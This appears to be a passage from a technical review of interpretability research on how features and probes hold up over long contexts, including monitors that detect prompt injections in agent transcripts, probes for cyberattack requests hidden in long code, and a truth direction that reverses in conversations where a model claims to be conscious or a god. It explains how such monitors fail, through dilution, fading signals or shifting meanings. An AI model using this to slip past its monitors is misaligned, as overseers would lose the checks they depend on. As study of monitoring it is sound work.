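Luo and colleagues then ran the transcripts through a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, as an outside monitor. They trained a linear probe on its layer-12 representations at the last token of the untrusted text, and applied it without retraining at six points 50 to 350 tokens later. They trained separate probes for the raw hidden states, for ordinary and Temporal SAE features, and for the slow and fast states of the Persistent SAE.

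At the end of the untrusted text, fast features and ordinary SAE features detected the injection best. Further from that text, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow states kept a clearer signal. Luo and colleagues plot these results without stating the values, so it is hard to say how many injections a real monitor would catch.

A fixed probe favors representations that change slowly. The raw hidden state may still contain the information at 350 tokens, but along a different direction that only a newly trained probe would find. The comparison also leaves out an ordinary SAE with a running average, which identified subjects well in the earlier tests. An even simpler baseline would store the highest probe score so far. Fast features detect the injection better when it appears, and a stored score doesn't fade, although it can't show whether the model still represents the injection.

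Failed attacks can also leave evidence of the injection in the later text. AgentDojo counts an attack as failed if the agent did not complete the attacker's goal, but the agent may still have started on it or written that it was ignoring a suspicious instruction. Attaching an identical continuation to transcripts with and without an injection would rule this out.

### Why the slow features must fire again

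The state of a slow feature $d$ tokens after the untrusted text has two parts:

$$h_j^{(t+d)} = \lambda_j^{d}\, h_j^{(t)} + (1-\lambda_j)\sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_j^{\,d-i}\, a_j^{(t+i)}.$$

The first term is what remains of the state at the end of the untrusted text, and the sum contains all activations since then. The slowest-decaying published feature has a half-life of about eight tokens, so after 350 tokens the first term shrinks to about one ten-trillionth of its original size, and the probe cannot be reading it. To keep even 10% for that long, a feature would need a coefficient of 0.993, and no published feature has a coefficient close to that.

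Luo and colleagues suggest that the signal comes from both the decayed state and renewed activation of the same features. That is reasonable for the first few dozen tokens. Beyond that, nearly all of the signal must come from renewed activation, unless some unpublished coefficients are much higher.

This changes how to interpret the Persistent SAE result. The SAE's running average combines scattered recent activations into a steadier reading, but it doesn't carry the injection across 350 tokens. At that range, either the later text must contain words that activate the features, or Gemma's hidden states must still hold information about the injection, which the encoder detects again. The identical-continuation test would distinguish these two cases. Setting all the SAE's states to zero at the end of the untrusted text and letting it continue would directly show how much the old state contributes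 at each distance.

### Pushing the monitor towards "yes"

A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Luo and colleagues therefore cut off each transcript at a chosen distance, added a question about whether to flag it for prompt injection, and altered Gemma's hidden state at the question's last token.

For each dictionary, they built a direction from the 128 features with the largest probe weights $\beta_j$, after adjusting the weights for each feature's scale:

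$$v = \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j\, W_{\text{dec}}[:,j].$$

They added this direction to the hidden state in one run and subtracted it in another. With $s(x)$ as the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", the effect at distance $d$ is

$$\Delta(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_i\Big[s\big(x_i^{(d)} + \alpha_i^{(d)} v\big) - s\big(x_i^{(d)} - \alpha_i^{(d)} v\big)\Big].$$

The factor $\alpha_i^{(d)}$ makes the added vector 10% as long as the hidden state. If the score difference is 1.2 after adding the direction and 0.4 after subtracting it, the effect is 0.4.

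Slow features had the largest and most consistently positive effect at all eight distances from 0 to 350 tokens. Directions from ordinary SAE features had small or negative effects.

This is good evidence that the slow-feature direction can influence the monitor's answer. It is weaker evidence that the monitor relies on a signal that has persisted, because the researchers add the same direction whether or not the signal is still there. Adding it could work just as well on a transcript that never contained an injection. It might even make "yes" more likely for any question, which the researchers could check by asking something unrelated, such as whether the transcript mentions a hotel. A better test of whether the monitor uses the signal would be to remove it and see whether the answer changes.

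Luo and colleagues also note that their experiment does not show that persistent states affect the original agent's actions, because Gemma only rereads transcripts that another model produced. Testing this would require an SAE for the agent's own model and new runs in which researchers alter the agent's hidden states as it acts.

### Steering text with Temporal SAE features

Bhalla and colleagues steered a model, meaning they changed what it wrote by increasing one feature at a time during generation. They tested 30 features and had Llama-3.3-70B grade whether the output contained the intended concept and whether it was coherent. They also checked the grading by hand.

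Stronger steering usually makes the concept more obvious and the text less coherent. The Temporal SAE's high-level features gave a better trade-off than those of the other SAEs tested, including the best one publicly available for the same model. They also worked over a wider range of steering strengths. With ordinary features, strong steering often made the model repeat a single token.

Bhalla and colleagues point out that steering usually keeps a feature active over a whole sequence, which is normal for a feature trained to stay active but rare in real text for a feature that represents a single word. This explanation is plausible, and the result is a practical reason to prefer high-level features for steering. But it provides little evidence about persistence in the language model, because the intervention renews the signal throughout. To test persistence, one could steer for 20 tokens,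 stop, and measure how long the concept remains in the text and in the hidden states. The hidden-state measurement would need the same new text in the steered and unsteered runs, since otherwise any difference could come from the words the model had just generated.

### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

Even a direction that persists may not mean the same thing later on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions together with each possible answer, and trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the answer to separate true answers from false ones. They then measured how well this "factuality" direction worked at different points in a conversation:

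$$\text{margin} = \sum_{i} \Big(\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\Big).$$

Here $\phi$ is the classifier's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the true answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the false one. A negative margin means false answers now score higher overall.

A simple prompt made the direction rank false answers above true ones. The user declared "opposite day", and the conversation included a few inverted answers. The direction may have been tracking which answer was expected rather than which was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day examples in the training data for their main experiments, to find a direction that this prompt would not reverse.

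That direction still reversed in longer conversations. They replayed one conversation about the model's consciousness and another in which the model makes spiritual claims about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin became negative for questions on the conversation's subject but changed little for general questions. The model's accuracy on the questions followed a similar pattern:

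| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

The direction's meaning may have changed, or it may always have represented something like "the answer that fits the current role", in which case "factuality" was the wrong label from the start. Two results favour the second explanation. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story about a language model gaining consciousness, clearly presented as fiction, had much less effect than the conversations. Under either explanation, a monitor based on this direction would fail in exactly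 the conversations where the model had started to make false claims.

*Representations in Motion* (2026) groups this work with several other studies in which representations reorganise as context accumulates. None of these studies directly shows that SAE features change meaning. Lampinen and colleagues did not test an SAE and used only a few conversations, some chosen for their extreme content. But their result is a good reason not to assume that a label based on short passages holds after fifty turns. The shift was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion version, so persistence studies on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B could easily miss it.

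They also found that in some conversations, steering along the same direction had opposite effects at different points. An intervention that works at the start of a conversation therefore needs testing again later.

To test whether an SAE feature's label still holds later in a conversation, one could prepare 100 short passages, half of which match the label, and insert each one separately after 0, 10 and 50 turns. The label holds if the feature distinguishes the two groups equally well each time. Some of the conversations should be about the feature's own subject, because Lampinen and colleagues found the reversals in conversations of that kind.

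### Probes trained on short prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested the move from short to long text at a much larger scale. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's hidden states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The long ones contained a request hidden in large amounts of code, and the harmless long comparison prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

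| Probe | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest value of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

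The simple average fails because the code dilutes the attack. Suppose 1,000 attack tokens score 2 each and 899,000 code tokens score −1. The average is then −0.997, almost the same as for harmless code.

An attention-weighted average gives more weight to relevant tokens, but enough irrelevant ones can still outweigh them. If each attack token in this example gets 148 times the weight of a code token, the attack receives only 14% of the total weight. In a prompt with 1,000 tokens of code, it would receive over 99%.

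Taking the highest value avoids dilution but increases the risk of false alarms. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, 900,000 tokens would produce at least one 59% of the time. One probe that used only maxima caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The ten-token window is a good compromise, since a single unusual token is less likely to dominate it. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

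These results apply to SAE features too. As a document grows, the average activation of a feature that fires in only one paragraph falls, while its maximum can rise but never fall. A threshold chosen on 256-token passages therefore won't have the same error rate on a 100,000-token transcript. The running average in the third row uses the same update as a Persistent SAE feature with a coefficient of 0.5, so smoothing alone does not solve the problem.

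The study also gives encouraging evidence that, for this concept, a probe trained on short prompts can still read hidden states after a very long context. Hidden states depend only on earlier tokens, so a request at the start of a long prompt has the same hidden states as it would in a short one. Only requests further along test whether a long preceding text disrupts the probe. Kramár and colleagues placed requests at the start, at the end, and before the final block of code, but their main results combine the three. If the placements were equally common, an overall miss rate of 3% means the probe missed at most 9% of the requests at the end.

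The probe's results don't show that the signal persists. The ten-token windows cover the request itself, so the probe can detect an attack even if the signal is gone a hundred tokens later. The short and long prompts also use different requests, so the lower miss rate on long prompts doesn't mean that attacks are easier to detect in them.

### Describing a whole document with 128 features

A turn-averaged SAE averages the hidden states first, so researchers don't have to choose how to combine token scores. Der and colleagues applied theirs to documents from LongBench v2, a benchmark of long texts, treating each document as a single turn. The documents were standalone texts rather than chatbot replies, and were roughly 150 times as long as the average training example.

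Der and colleagues describe two examples. In a 26,920-token investment document, the turn-averaged SAE had active features for macroeconomics, index funds and stock advice, while the single-token SAE had none for macroeconomics. In a 30,023-token paper on rendering grass, the turn-averaged SAE had active features for computer graphics and academic writing, while the single-token SAE had none for computer graphics. The turn-averaged SAE also had an active feature for "Video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations", which is at best loosely related to the paper.

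The researchers selected these two documents by hand from about 50 and gave no score for the comparison. The examples show that the method can produce sensible descriptions at this length, but not how often it does. A better test would draw documents at random, cut each one to 200, 2,000 and 20,000 tokens, and have judges count the subjects that each description omits or wrongly includes. This test would still not measure persistence, because averaging discards the timing.

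### Smaller graphs of how features affect each other

Turn-level features are also useful for attribution graphs, which estimate how features in one layer affect features in later layers and the model's output. Each active feature is a node, and each connection has a weight that estimates the size of the effect. With $k$ active features in each of $L$ layers, a graph has about $N \times L \times k$ nodes for $N$ tokens but only $T \times L \times k$ for $T$ turns. Der and colleagues give the example of a ten-turn conversation with 250 tokens, four layers and 128 active features:

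$$250 \times 4 \times 128 = 128{,}000, \qquad 10 \times 4 \times 128 = 5{,}120.$$

Using turn-level nodes instead of token-level ones divides the number of nodes by the average number of tokens per turn. An average of 25 is low, since assistant turns in the training data averaged about 168 tokens. At that length, the same ten turns would give about 860,000 token-level nodes but still only 5,120 turn-level ones.

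One experiment tested whether these graphs identify the relevant part of a long instruction. The system prompt had twelve paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and each of eight questions targeted one paragraph. The targeted paragraph's share of the total effect was always higher than with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Single-token features gave very similar results, so the smaller graph lost little accuracy in this test.

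In a 14-turn conversation, the model first refused a user's requests, then complied, and then produced repetitive nonsense. The full turn-level graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million connections, which automatic pruning reduced to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 connections. Der and colleagues then traced the repetitive output by hand to a feature for jailbreak prompts, then to earlier features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. The resulting account is readable, but other people might have chosen a different path through the 110,000 connections.

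### 36,000 interventions on the graphs

The connection weights are only approximations, because they are calculated on the assumption that small changes in a feature have proportional effects. Der and colleagues checked them on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. They took the 40 connections with the largest weights in each graph. For each connection, they pushed the hidden states along the source feature's direction at every token of that feature's turn, and measured the change in the target feature's score before thresholding. They did this for three kinds of SAE, for a total of 36,000 interventions.

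The predicted direction of change was correct for at least 95% of connections in every graph. Predicted and observed effect sizes were substantially correlated, though less so for the turn-averaged SAE than for the other two. The correlations fell as conversations got longer. Der and colleagues attribute this to indirect effects that the approximation ignores and that accumulate over longer texts.

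Part of the decline could come from the comparison itself. For a turn-averaged feature with activation $\alpha$ in a turn of $n$ tokens, the weight is the average effect of a one-unit push at one token, multiplied by $\alpha$. The intervention, as they describe it, makes a one-unit push at all $n$ tokens. If effects were exactly proportional, the two would be related by

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\alpha}{n} \times \text{observed effect}.$$

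Suppose two source features each have an activation of 5, one in a 50-token turn and the other in a 250-token turn, and pushing either one changes its target by 0.6. Their weights are 0.06 and 0.012, even though their observed effects are equal. Longer conversations may have turns of more varied lengths, which would lower the correlation between weights and observed effects even if the approximation were perfect. Multiplying each observed effect by $\alpha/n$, the source feature's activation divided by the number of tokens in its turn, before the comparison would show how much of the decline remains.

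At around 168 tokens per turn, six turns come to only about 1,000 tokens. The decline over this range is a reason not to use these weights for much longer transcripts without running new interventions. Two other measures, which estimate how much of the model's computation passes through known features, improved with conversation length. The graph of a longer conversation can therefore look more complete even as its individual connections become less reliable.

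### Features in reasoning traces

Models that solve problems step by step can write thousands of tokens before answering, so their reasoning would be a natural place to look for persistent features. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) applies a Temporal SAE to such text, but it tracks features over training rather than through a solution.

The paper studies reinforcement learning that rewards a model for each correct final answer to a mathematics problem. The researchers trained a Temporal SAE on layer 16 of a model that had finished training on all the problems, then applied the dictionary, without retraining it, to models trained only on easy, medium or hard problems. They scored each feature by how strongly and broadly it fired on a list of reasoning-related words, compared with other words. By this measure, 5 new features emerged only in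 training on easy problems, 4 only on medium ones and 35 only on hard ones.

More new features did not mean better reasoning. Training on hard problems gave the worst results and often strengthened features for surface details, such as letters that name points in geometry. The score depends on particular words, which the token-injection tests showed are a poor guide to reasoning. A fixed dictionary makes features comparable between models but could miss features that exist only in the models trained on a subset.

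The researchers also used the features to intervene in training. They gave more weight to tokens that preceded larger changes in reasoning features, and when every attempt at a problem had the same result, they used feature activity as a substitute reward. The model averaged 38.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.7% after ordinary training on all problems. Most of that gain comes from AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition on which the score rose from 10% to 16.7%, or two more correct answers. The gain is too small to show that the features guide training well.

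Studying persistence here would require solutions with labelled steps. For example, a feature that represents "assuming the opposite for a contradiction" should stay active until the contradiction appears, whether that takes 100 tokens or 5,000, and then stop.

### Designing a long-context test

A useful test of persistence over 50,000 tokens could compare two versions of a transcript, one containing a short passage such as a prompt injection and the other a control passage of the same length and format. The text after the passage must be identical in both versions. Some transcripts should also include a known point where the feature ought to switch off, such as when the user cancels an earlier instruction, because a feature that never switches off is as unhelpful to a monitor as one that fades too soon.

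Distance is difficult to isolate because the position of the reading equals the position of the passage plus the distance between them. Changing the distance must therefore change at least one of the other two. Two series of transcripts solve this problem:

| Series | Passage ends at token | Signal read at token |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed passage | 1,000 | 1,100; 2,000; 11,000; 51,000 |
| Fixed reading | 50,900; 50,000; 41,000; 1,000 | 51,000 |

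Both series cover distances of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 tokens. If the signal weakens similarly in both, distance is the likely cause. If it weakens only in the fixed-passage series, the more likely cause is the late position of the reading, whose effects include any failure of the SAE beyond its training context length.

Test documents should not appear in the data used to select features, train probes or set thresholds. For prompt injections, the attack's wording and the agent's task should also be new, since a probe may otherwise recognise a familiar attack. Each transcript counts as one observation, so fifty transcripts of 50,000 tokens provide only fifty independent cases of remembering or forgetting, even though they contain 2.5 million hidden states.

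At each distance, one would compare the original probe with a newly trained one, a running average of ordinary features and a stored maximum score. The intervention should then remove the signal instead of adding it. Let $s$ be the model's preference for the answer "yes, there was an injection", and $s_{-j}$ the same preference after resetting the projection on feature $j$'s decoder direction to its usual level at every token after the passage. The extent to which the model relies on the feature is

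$$U_j(d) = \mathbb{E}\big[s - s_{-j} \,\big|\, \text{A}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s - s_{-j} \,\big|\, \text{C}\big].$$

Subtracting the result for C removes any general effect of altering the hidden states. Removing random directions with equally large projections would be a further control. One can also run the test on a group of related features, because removing a single feature may have no effect if others carry the same information.

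| Original probe at distance $d$ | New probe at distance $d$ | Effect of removing the signal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Clear | The signal persists along the same direction, and the model uses it |
| Works | Works | None | The signal persists, but the answer does not depend on it or the model has another copy |
| Fails | Works | None | The information persists along a different direction |
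| Fails | Fails | None | The hidden states tested contain no linear trace of the passage |

In the last case, the model may still answer correctly, because attention gives it access to the original passage when it processes the question. Blocking attention from the question to that passage would test this. If the answer then becomes wrong, the model was retrieving the information on demand, and a monitor that reads only the tokens in between could not have detected it.
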